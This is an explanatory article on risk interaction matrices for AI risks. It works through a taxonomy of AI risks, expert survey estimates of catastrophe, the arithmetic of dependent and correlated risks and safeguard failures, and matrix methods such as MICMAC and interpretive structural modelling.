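# Risk interaction matrices in the assessment of AI risks

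## What is a risk interaction matrix?

A risk interaction matrix is a square table with the same list of risks down its side and across its top. Each cell stands for a pair of risks, and the assessor notes in it whether one affects or accompanies the other, and sometimes how strongly. The format comes from project management and corporate risk assessment. Its appeal for AI is that existing lists of AI risks leave out these connections.

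The list that matters most here is a risk taxonomy, meaning a structured list that sorts risks into named categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The project has its home at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In shortened form, the taxonomy looks like this:

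| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1 Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair discrimination; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 unequal performance across groups |
| 2 Privacy and security | 2.1 compromise of privacy; 2.2 security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3 Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 loss of consensus reality |
| 4 Malicious actors | 4.1 disinformation and surveillance at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks and weapons; 4.3 fraud and manipulation |
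| 5 Human-computer interaction | 5.1 overreliance and unsafe use; 5.2 loss of human agency |
| 6 Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 power centralization; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 devaluation of human effort; 6.4 competitive dynamics; 6.5 governance failure; 6.6 environmental harm |
| 7 AI system safety | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 lack of robustness; 7.4 lack of transparency; 7.5 AI welfare; 7.6 multi-agent risks |

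(Names are safer than numbers when copying this list. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, 4.2 and 4.3 have changed places.)

Two entries in the taxonomy, overreliance (5.1) and compromise of privacy (2.1), plausibly affect each other. Slattery and colleagues note in their definition of overreliance that malicious actors can exploit a user's trust to harvest information. In the other direction, a widely reported leak of private chats would probably make some users more guarded. The taxonomy lists both risks but doesn't record either link. Slattery and colleagues include this among their limitations, writing that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks".

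*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from the 24 subdomains, using a survey of 272 experts. For each risk within their competence, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining those 18 figures into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about joint probability and they think catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

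AISES's *Discussion of Connections Between Risks*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, explains that AI risks reinforce each other. Working out which risks do so, and in what way, is harder than knowing that it happens.

### A small example

Here is a matrix for four of the MIT subdomains. A plus means the risk in the row makes the risk in the column more likely, and a minus means less likely.

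| If this occurs | Competitive dynamics | Security vulnerabilities | Compromise of privacy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | ■ | + | | |
| Security vulnerabilities | | ■ | + | |
| Compromise of privacy | | | ■ | − |
| Overreliance | | | + | ■ |

The three pluses are based on the MIT definitions: developers in a race release unsafe systems, attackers who exploit a flaw gain access to private data, and trusting users give information away. The minus is a guess about how people react to a leak. Eight of the twelve usable cells are blank, and a blank is ambiguous unless someone has recorded whether it means "no link" or "nobody looked".

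A risk interaction matrix is different from what most people call a "risk matrix", which is a grid that plots each risk by its likelihood and severity. Curtis and Carey (2012) present the same twelve business risks in both forms in *Risk Assessment in Practice*, a guide for COSO, an American body that issues guidance on corporate risk management. On their grid, which they call a heat map, supply chain disruption is one dot, at 4.8 for impact and 3.7 for likelihood on scales that end at five. On their "risk interaction map", it has its own row and column, and an X marks each risk it interacts with. A thirteenth risk would add one dot to the grid but 24 cells to the interaction map.

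### What a mark in a cell can mean

The mark, word or number in a cell is called an interaction score, and the simplest is an X. The designer of a matrix has to decide at least three things about the score, and two matrices that look alike may reflect different decisions.

One is direction. Marle and Vidal (2008), in *Potential Applications of DSM Principles in Project Risk Management*, worked with three tables in succession. They began with a directed yes-or-no table of which risk may cause which. They then replaced each yes with a strength between 0 and 1. Finally they averaged the two directions, so that the cell for risks $i$ and $j$ holds the same number as the cell for $j$ and $i$. (They reserve the name "Risk Interaction Matrix" for that symmetric table, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

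Averaging the two probabilities for a pair of risks hides which risk is more likely to trigger the other. In a seven-risk example from *Modelling Risk Interactions to Re-evaluate Risks in Project Management* (Fang, Marle and Vidal, 2010), risk 2 triggers risk 6 with probability 0.39, while risk 6 triggers risk 2 with probability 0.08. Averaging puts 0.235 in both cells. This was enough for Marle and Vidal, who wanted to group closely linked risks so that managers could coordinate them more easily, but it doesn't help a manager decide which of the two risks to stop first.

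Another choice is whether to mark each interaction with a sign, plus if one risk worsens the other and minus if it eases it. Curtis and Carey mention both risks that amplify each other and "natural hedges", where one risk offsets another. An X could stand for either. In the small matrix above, overreliance worsens the privacy risk, but a privacy leak eases overreliance. If Xs replaced the plus and the minus, the two risks would seem to worsen each other.

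Then there is strength. The cell may hold only a mark for presence, or a word from an ordinal scale (low, medium, high, with an order but no distances between the steps), or a number. If the number is a genuine probability, arithmetic becomes possible. Fang and colleagues give risk 6 a 1% chance of occurring on its own. But three other risks can trigger it, and adding up those routes gives

$$0.01 + 0.42 \times 0.350 + 0.39 \times 0.245 + 0.22 \times 0.264 \approx 0.31$$

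where each product is the chance that a link fires multiplied by the probability of the risk at its start, itself already adjusted for links. For the whole table at once the formula is $P = (I - A)^{-1}s$, with $A$ the matrix of link probabilities, $s$ the list of stand-alone probabilities and $I$ the identity matrix. Strictly speaking, 0.31 is an expected number of occurrences, since Fang and colleagues let a risk happen more than once. After the adjustment risk 6 moves from fifth place in the priority list to first. The inputs are illustrative, so the example establishes that links can overturn a ranking and leaves open how often they do.

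### Four relations that end up in the same cell

Even when the direction, sign and strength of an interaction are settled, "these two risks interact" can mean several things. Four of these meanings need separate names because they call for different responses.

Propagation, the most familiar type of interaction, happens when one risk occurs and causes another or makes it more likely. For example, an attacker might find a flaw in a company's AI assistant and use it to read customers' messages, so that a security failure causes a privacy failure. Propagation has a direction, from the first risk to the second, and fixing the flaw would prevent leaks by that route.

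Two or more failures have a common cause when a single condition produces them all and none of them causes the others. Saeri and colleagues observe that one AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and accelerate weapons development. Suppose a developer releases such a model with weak safeguards, and both malware and propaganda follow. Taking down the propaganda does nothing about the malware, while better safeguards on the model could reduce both. The list of risks in a matrix may not include "weak safeguards on a widely used model", in which case the matrix links the two effects but has no row for their cause.

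Two failures are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if $P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A) \times P(B)$. Suppose an auditor checks 100 chatbots and finds ten that leak personal data, ten that give out dangerous falsehoods, and six that do both. If the failures were independent, she would expect only about one chatbot to do both, so the failures are correlated. But she can't tell from these counts whether one failure leads to the other, whether the six chatbots run on the same underlying model, or whether their makers were careless about everything.

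Two risks amplify each other when together they do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine does little harm to a patient who checks with a pharmacist, and a patient who believes everything the chatbot tells him is fine as long as its answers are right. But a patient who believes a wrong dose may be poisoned. Neither risk has to make the other more likely. If the chatbot's error rate is the same for trusting and wary users, the two risks are statistically independent but still amplify each other.

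Real pairs of risks, such as competitive dynamics and governance failure, often interact in more than one of these ways. Saeri and colleagues argue that a race puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to press governments for weaker regulation, which is propagation. Weak regulation presumably lets the race run faster, which is propagation in the other direction. A reckless race without regulators may well also do more damage than the two problems would separately. A matrix that marks interactions with an X would use a single X for all of these effects.

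Overlap between two categories can also produce a false positive. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks and weapons". An assessor who marks that pair as interacting may only have noticed that one event fits both categories.

### Where the method comes from

Asking about events in pairs goes back to cross-impact analysis, a forecasting method in which people estimate how one event would change the probability of each other event. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966. It began as a card game, which Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away for its hundredth anniversary. Each card named a future event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened.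 If it did, they turned the card over to find its effects on other cards, such as raising the probability of event 12 by 10 percent and lowering that of event 53 by 15 percent.

In the later version of the matrix, each cell holds a conditional probability. In Gordon's four-event table, event 1 has an initial probability of 0.25, which rises to 0.60 if event 2 occurs and falls to 0.15 if event 3 occurs. Unlike an X, these probabilities can be checked for consistency. Suppose two events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and the experts accounted for the possibility of each event when estimating the other's probability. The probability of the first event given the second must then lie between 0.17 and 0.83. If an expert answers 0.9, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

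The other source of the risk interaction matrix is the design structure matrix of systems engineering, a square table of tasks or components with a mark wherever one depends on another. In *DSM − Where It's Been − Where It Needs to Go*, Steward (2007) traces his idea to the early 1960s and an internal General Electric report of 1968. It appeared in print in 1981. Steward wanted to show circuits, where A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, because engineers who broke every problem into a hierarchy could not represent them. Marle and Vidal similarly replaced tasks with risks because the usual methods of project risk management missed loops and chain reactions.

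The two traditions use opposite layouts, which can cause misreadings. Gordon puts the event that acts on another in the row, while Marle and Vidal put the risk that acts on another in the column. The same mark in the same cell therefore indicates influence in opposite directions.

### How many questions a matrix asks

A set of $n$ risks has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and twice as many directed links. The 24 MIT subdomains make 276 pairs and 552 directed links. At two minutes a link, one expert would need more than 18 hours to judge them all. Asking separately about all four relations takes 1,380 judgements (552 for propagation, which has a direction, and 276 for each of the others). The same 24 risks also form 2,024 triples, which a square table has no cells for.

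In this field, 24 is not an unusual size. Gordon reports that most cross-impact studies include between 10 and 40 events, which gives 90 to 1,560 directed links. The number of links is an obvious reason to shorten the list first. Curtis and Carey describe a company that identifies 60 risks, enough for 1,770 pairs, and evaluates interactions only for the highest-rated ones. A shortlist of twelve, for example, would leave 66 pairs.

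Assessing only the top-ranked risks for interactions saves effort, but it is hard to reconcile with Curtis and Carey's own observation that risks which seem insignificant alone can cause great damage when they interact. In Fang and colleagues' example, the risk that ranks first once interactions are considered starts with a probability of 1% and ranks fifth out of seven. A manager who kept only the top four would have dropped it before examining its links.

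## How much does it matter whether AI risks occur together?

Filling in hundreds of matrix cells is worth the effort only if the links between risks change the answer to some question. How much they change it depends on the question. For the 24 AI risks in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years could be anywhere from about 22% to 100%, depending on how the risks are related. The chance that all ten safeguards in a stack fail can differ by a factor of a billion, but the expected total loss may not change at all.

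### Where the probabilities come from

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Each expert rated only the risks they were familiar with, so the number of experts per risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

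MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, has published the wording of the severity question. For one risk at a time, it asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. Each level came with descriptions for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
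| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

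(Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level, because the researchers raised the top threshold after a pilot test and left a gap.)

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, which makes "catastrophic" a broad category. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the damage would count as catastrophic even in a future that was going well overall. Others wrote of a threshold of $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion divided by five. So a "catastrophe" in these figures can be either a single disaster or losses that build up slowly.

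The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
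| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Another 13 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. 5% is a safe minimum for the remaining six, because Saeri and colleagues report that all 24 risks stay at or above 5% even with mitigations.

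These percentages summarize what the experts believe, and Saeri and colleagues don't present them as calibrated frequencies. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The results agree with those from forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts how one risk affects another. They list this as a limitation and give the example that disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions are linked. Some experts brought up links anyway. One chose three top concerns because they might combine, with a few AI companies gathering most of the data and selling it to a government for surveillance. Another described multi-agent risks as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. But the researchers published only three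 to five selected comments per risk, so we can't tell from them how many experts had such links in mind.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

It's easiest to start with two risks. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$$

The survey gives a 21.5% probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for one from cyberattacks and weapons, but it doesn't give the probability of both. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 4.5% and the chance of at least one is 38%. If they never happen together, the chance of at least one is 42.5%. If every catastrophe from weapons is also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, it's 21.5%.

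The same calculation for all 24 risks, using the minimum of 10% for 18 of them and 5% for the other six, gives the following result under independence:

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 0.89$$

Putting in the exact figures for the top five raises this to 93%. But independence is an assumption, and without it the survey's figures allow a wide range of answers. The limits are known as Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For risks with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ they are

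$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min(1,\; p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

The chance of at least one catastrophe is lowest when the less likely catastrophes happen only together with the most likely one, and highest when catastrophes coincide as rarely as possible. Here the largest single probability is 21.5%, and the minimums alone add up to 210%, well over 100%. The chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 21.5% to 100%.

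Neither extreme is plausible, but a fairly ordinary kind of dependence moves the result far from 89%. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that an AI race gets out of hand. If it does, 18 of the risks each have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six each have a 20% chance. If it doesn't, the chances are 2.5% and 1.25%. Averaged over the two cases, these come to 10% and 5%, the same minimums as before. If the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 53%.

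Disagreement among the experts can have a similar effect. Saeri and colleagues report that the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. In an extreme case, half the panel would give 18 risks a 20% chance each and six risks 10% each, while the other half would give every risk zero. The averages would again be 10% and 5%. If all the experts regarded the risks as independent, the pessimists would have to put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 99% and the optimists at zero, for an average of about 50%. Someone who had only the average for each risk, and treated the risks as independent, would get 89%.

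Mitigation also looks less useful if the risks are assumed to be independent rather than nested. In the published figures for the mitigations scenario, the measures nearly halve the largest risks. With those figures, and 5% wherever there is no better figure, the chance of any catastrophe falls from 93% to about 81% if the risks are independent, and from 21.5% to 12% if they are nested.

Dependence would still matter a great deal if the experts were too pessimistic. If every minimum were ten times too high, so that the real figures were 1% and 0.5%, the probability of at least one risk occurring would be 19% under independence, with limits of 1% and 21%. Assuming independence is close to assuming the worst when probabilities are this small, because risks rarely coincide by chance and the total is therefore close to the sum of the individual probabilities.

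### Categories that overlap

The 24 risks overlap, but all of these calculations treat them as separate. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, fits both "cyberattacks and weapons", which covers people using AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities", which covers harm from what an AI system is able to do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues chose comments to illustrate each risk, and they used the same one, about criminals adding AI to their hacking tools, for security vulnerabilities, for cyberattacks and weapons, and for fraud.

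Other categories cause the rest. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, who calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race between developers might lead someone to release a system that kills a million people, and that catastrophe would probably belong under another category too.

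The experts dealt with this in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low chance of harm, arguing that its consequences are better counted under the risks it leads to. Adding or multiplying the panel's averages therefore counts an unknown number of catastrophes more than once.

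One crude way to reduce the double counting is to keep a single risk from each of the seven domains. Using the published figures for four of them (dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralization, and false information) and 5% for each of the other three, assuming independence gives 62% instead of 93%. This list still includes dangerous capabilities and weapons, which overlap. The 89% figure is best treated as an illustration of the arithmetic, not as the panel's forecast.

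### Safeguards that must all fail

When risks tend to occur together, the chance of at least one catastrophe goes down. But if a disaster requires all the safeguards to fail, anything that makes them fail together makes the disaster more likely.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards at once, so that if one fails, another may still work. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one good safeguard, which fails with a probability of 0.01, with ten mediocre ones, which each fail with a probability of 0.1. If the mediocre safeguards fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 0.1, which makes the ten together ten times as likely to fail as the single good one.

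To see where the difference comes from, write the probability as a chain:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $F_1$ means that the first safeguard fails, and so on. Under independence every factor is 0.1. Under perfect correlation the first factor is 0.1 and all the others are 1, since whatever defeats the first safeguard defeats the rest. A tenth safeguard reduces the risk only if it might still work when the other nine have failed.

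Reliability engineers use a simple formula, the beta-factor model, for cases in between. They split each safeguard's failure probability $q$ into two parts. A share $\beta$ comes from a common cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest comes from faults that strike each safeguard independently. For $n$ safeguards, the chance that all fail is roughly

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n$$

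With $q = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the common cause contributes 0.01 however many safeguards there are:

| Number of safeguards | Independent | A tenth of failures from a common cause | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

So even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are independent, the combined failure probability is a hundred million times higher than under full independence. The third safeguard helps a little, and after that more of the same kind are almost useless. Even a one-in-a-million chance of something disabling all ten would make the true probability about ten thousand times the independent figure. It's hard to imagine how a developer could rule out common causes that precisely, so an estimate like one in ten billion mostly reflects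 the assumption of independence.

The model also suggests how to spend a safety budget. Halving the common cause would cut the chance of total failure from 0.01 to 0.005, while an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would leave it where it is. A worse safeguard that doesn't share the weakness could do better than either. If it fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, it brings the total down to 0.003. Dung and Mai draw the same conclusion for research on AI alignment: a less reliable technique often deserves priority if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. (They also examine how far seven existing techniques overlap.)

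For AI, a possible common cause of failure is competitive pressure on a developer. Ten safety measures may have quite different technical weaknesses, but a company that fears losing a race could skip or weaken all of them in the same week. Saeri and colleagues worry about something similar on a larger scale. Their experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with the risks, but a race could weaken both at once, leaving neither able to make up for the other's failures.

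The value of 0.1 for $\beta$ is only an illustration. Estimating $\beta$ for real AI safeguards would require evidence about why they fail.

### When losses add up, and when they multiply

For some purposes dependence doesn't matter. The expected number of catastrophes among the 24 risks is the sum of their probabilities, at least 2.1, whether or not the risks are related. (This counts a catastrophe twice if it falls under two headings.)

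Whether the risks occur together affects how the catastrophes are distributed. If each risk has exactly its minimum probability and all are independent, there's an 84% chance of between one and four catastrophes, and less than one chance in a thousand of eight or more. If the risks are nested, there's a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of at least 18 at once. The average number of catastrophes is the same in both cases, but a government would need very different plans for them.

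The same is true of financial losses, as long as they simply add. A cyberattack that shuts down payment systems and a wave of false information that sets off a bank run might each have a 10% chance of happening and each cost $100 billion. The expected total is then $20 billion, regardless of how the two are related. But the chance of losing $200 billion is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together, so an insurer covering both with $150 billion in reserves would be ten times as likely to fail in the second case.

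Amplification is different because it raises the expected total itself. Suppose that both events together cost $500 billion, because people who can't withdraw their money are more inclined to believe that it's gone. The expected total is now

$$E(\text{total}) = p_1 L_1 + p_2 L_2 + P(\text{both}) \times X$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the separate losses and $X$ is the extra loss when both occur, here $300 billion.

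| How the two events are related | Chance of both | Expected total if losses add | Expected total with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Independent | 1% | $20 billion | $23 billion |
| Always together | 10% | $20 billion | $50 billion |

Amplification raises the expected total damage even when the events are independent, but only slightly, because independent events rarely coincide. With amplification, the expected total also depends on how correlated the events are. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both the chance that the two events coincide and the extra damage if they do. The extra damage can be negative. For example, two attacks on the same power grid may do less than twice the damage of one, because the second may hit a grid that is already down. Some combinations do extra damage only when three or more risks coincide, which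 a formula for pairs can't account for.

Dependence leaves the expected total unchanged only if the individual probabilities already include the effects of the links. In the example by Fang and colleagues, adding up the stand-alone probabilities would count risk 6 at 0.01 instead of 0.31. The Delphi question asked about harm "from" each risk but didn't specify which kind of probability the experts should give. The expert who put governance failure at 40% included its knock-on effects, while the one who gave lack of transparency a low figure mostly left them out. Anyone who plans to add such estimates should tell the experts beforehand which kind to give.

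## How is a matrix built and read?

Most of the choices made in building a risk interaction matrix can change which risk ranks highest. A small invented example shows how. Each cell holds a grade, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly), for how much the risk in the row influences the risk in the column.

| Influence of row on column | Competitive dynamics | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | False information | Row sum |
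|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| False information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

The first row has a 3 because developers in a race might skip the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability. The second row also has a 3 because a model that can design a pathogen makes an attack easier. The third row starts with a 1 because a government that sees an AI-assisted cyberattack might speed up its own AI program.

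A row sum adds up a risk's direct influence on the others, and a column sum adds up their influence on it. Dangerous capabilities have the highest row sum, with competitive dynamics just behind. (A reader used to the opposite layout, with causes in the columns, would put weapons first.)

### Fixing the list

Michel Godet and a colleague, Duperrin, devised the MICMAC method in the early 1970s for a study of nuclear energy in France. *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, by Arcade, Godet and colleagues, describes the whole procedure. It suggests starting with a long list of items from brainstorming and interviews, which the group then merges, splits and prunes to no more than about 80. The group also writes a glossary entry for each item so that everyone grades the same thing.

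Merging or splitting categories can change the ranking even if nobody changes their mind about the risks. Suppose the group merges dangerous capabilities and weapons because they overlap too much, and keeps the higher grade wherever the two differ. The row sums are now 4 for competitive dynamics, 3 for the merged risk and 1 for false information, so competitive dynamics come first. The strong link from dangerous capabilities to weapons is no longer counted, because both are now in the same category. If the group instead splits "weapons and cyberattacks" in two and both halves keep the old grades, the row sum for dangerous capabilities rises from 6 to 9, while the sum for competitive dynamics rises only from 5 to 6.

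### Wording the question

For MICMAC, the group asks whether the first variable in each pair directly influences the second. Arcade and colleagues warn against marking an influence when it passes through another variable on the list, or when the two variables merely share a common cause.

The grades cover only direct effects because the later arithmetic adds the indirect ones. Suppose the group gave competitive dynamics a 1 for weapons and a 1 for false information only because a race leads to dangerous capabilities, which then lead to both. Each indirect effect would be counted twice, once in the grade and once in the later arithmetic. Removing the two grades lowers the row sum for competitive dynamics from 5 to 3.

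They also recommend that, when two variables seem to influence each other, the group favour the more direct link and hesitate to keep both. This is harder to accept, because in the example it would probably delete the 1 from dangerous capabilities back to competitive dynamics, and with it a feedback loop that a matrix is supposed to reveal.

The answers in a matrix can also depend on the verb in the question. *Where have all the equations gone?* (Settanni, Heijungs and Srai, 2022) reviewed 50 applications of matrix methods, nearly all to risks in supply chains. The question was whether one item "influences" another in about 48% of them, and whether it "leads to" or "helps achieve" another in about 32%. An expert could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Neither wording separates a risk that makes another more likely from one that makes it more harmful, so an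 assessor who needs that distinction has to ask about each effect separately.

### Choosing a scale

MICMAC grades influence from 1 to 3, with an empty cell for no influence and an optional mark for a potential one. DEMATEL, a related method, usually has five grades. *Developing age-friendly spaces through a gerontechnological lens*, a study of technology for older people, uses a DEMATEL scale from 0 ("no influence") to 4 ("very high influence"). Interpretive structural modelling uses only yes and no, and cross-impact analysis uses probabilities. In 54% of the studies that Settanni and colleagues reviewed, the experts graded the strength of the links.

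A yes-or-no scale is quicker, but it doesn't record how strong each influence is. If every grade above 0 in the example becomes a 1, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tie for first place because each influences three other risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), on general-purpose AI, suggests mapping causes and effects as boxes and arrows, where boxes with more outgoing arrows may be especially crucial. Counting the outgoing arrows in such a map of the example would give the same tie.

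The scales that start at 0 have no negative values, so they can't show that one risk reduces another, but a conditional probability can.

### Collecting and combining the answers

Arcade and colleagues prefer to have a group of at most 12 people fill in the table together, row by row. For 70 variables, the group answers nearly 5,000 questions in a seminar of two or three days, within a project that can take three to six months. Working together helps the participants learn what the others mean by each variable. But Arcade and colleagues admit that people with dominant expertise can bias the result, and that a group can agree and still be wrong.

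Emilio Fontela and André Gabus, who developed DEMATEL at the Battelle Institute in Geneva in the early 1970s, instead had experts fill in questionnaires separately. This keeps the answers independent and preserves a record of disagreement, at least until someone combines them.

Suppose five experts grade the influence of false information on competitive dynamics, and their answers are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3. The median is 0, and so is the majority's answer. The mean is 0.6, which puts a link in the table that four of the five experts reject. Perhaps the fifth knows something, such as a case where an exaggerated report about a rival's progress made a company hurry. A discussion could bring that out, but an average hides it. A mean of 1.5 is similarly ambiguous, since it can come from a panel that agrees on a weak-to-moderate link or from one that is split between 0 and 3. The safest course is to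 use the Delphi method, as Saeri and colleagues did, concentrate on the cells with the widest spread, and publish that spread along with the result. (Averaging grades also assumes that the steps between them are equal, which is a separate problem.)

Settanni and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 50 studies explained how the experts took part. Studies that collected each expert's answer separately nearly always averaged the answers, and those that collected a group answer rarely explained how the experts reached it. Only two explicitly used a vote. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for the most advanced AI as underexplored.

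### Setting a cut-off

Experts who look for connections between risks tend to find them. Arcade and colleagues report that a satisfactory matrix is about 20% full on average. For the 24 MIT subdomains, that would be about 110 of the 552 possible directed links. The invented matrix is 75% full. One remedy is to set a cut-off and treat links below it as absent.

The cut-off matters most in interpretive structural modelling (ISM), which the American systems scientist John Warfield introduced in papers from 1973 and 1974. Each cell holds a 1 if the row item influences the column item and a 0 if it doesn't. The analyst then works out which items can reach which others through any chain of links, and arranges them in levels, so that influence runs from the base of the diagram to the top. Items that can all reach each other share a level. In matrix form,

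$$T = \#\,(I + G)^{\,n-1}$$

where $G$ is the yes-or-no matrix, $n$ is the number of items, and $\#$ means that every positive number becomes a 1. The identity matrix $I$ lets each item reach itself. The exponent is $n-1$ because no chain between two items needs more steps than that.

If every grade above 0 counts as a link, all four risks in the example can reach each other. Even false information reaches dangerous capabilities, by way of weapons and then competitive dynamics. $T$ consists entirely of ones, and there are no levels to draw. But if only grades of 2 and 3 count, three links remain:

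- competitive dynamics → dangerous capabilities
- dangerous capabilities → weapons and cyberattacks
- dangerous capabilities → false information

Now there are three levels, with competitive dynamics at the base, dangerous capabilities in the middle, and the other two at the top. This is a clear and persuasive picture, but the cut-off produced it. Every feedback loop in the original table includes a link with a grade of 1, so dropping the weak links removes all of them. An analyst who uses a cut-off should therefore show what happens at the next one up and the next one down. (With a cut-off of 3, false information drops out of the diagram altogether.)

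ISM can also save the experts time by assuming that if A influences B and B influences C, then A influences C. This assumption, called transitivity, lets a computer skip questions whose answers follow from earlier ones (Warfield, 1992). By Warfield's rule of thumb, which Settanni and colleagues reproduce, $p$ participants need $e^2\sqrt{p}/600$ hours for $e$ items, or about three hours for ten people and 24 risks. But influence can fade along a chain. If a race slightly worsens security and poor security slightly worsens fraud, the race may still have no noticeable effect on fraud.

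### An application of ISM to AI

*Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies ISM to eight areas that help companies develop AI ethically, such as coordination, standards and human resources. The procedure is the same as for risks. Ten experts judged whether each of the 28 pairs was linked in one direction, the other, both or neither, and found no link in half of the pairs.

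Human resources and coordination are at the base of the diagram, as the areas that drive the rest, and stakeholders and strategy are at the top. The experts saw no relationship between human resources and technology, but the final table has one because human resources influence project administration, which influences technology. ISM is designed to add such indirect links, so a 1 in a finished table may be a link that the experts rejected when asked about it directly.

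The analysis also contains mistakes. Coordination reaches technology in three steps, through human resources and project administration, but the final table has a 0 for that pair. Settanni and colleagues criticise checking such chains by hand, and a standard computer routine would have found this one. The classification of the areas has a larger problem. Stakeholders and strategy each reach only two of the eight areas, counting themselves, and all eight areas reach them. They are the most dependent areas in the table, but Akbar and colleagues classify both as independent, with strong driving power and weak dependence. A company that followed the classification would start with two areas that have almost no influence on the others, according to the table.

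### Counting indirect influence

Row sums leave out influence that passes through another risk. In the example, competitive dynamics have only a weak direct effect on weapons, but they have a strong effect on dangerous capabilities, which have a strong effect on weapons. MICMAC includes such routes by multiplying the matrix by itself. (The name is a French abbreviation for cross-impact matrix multiplication applied to classification.)

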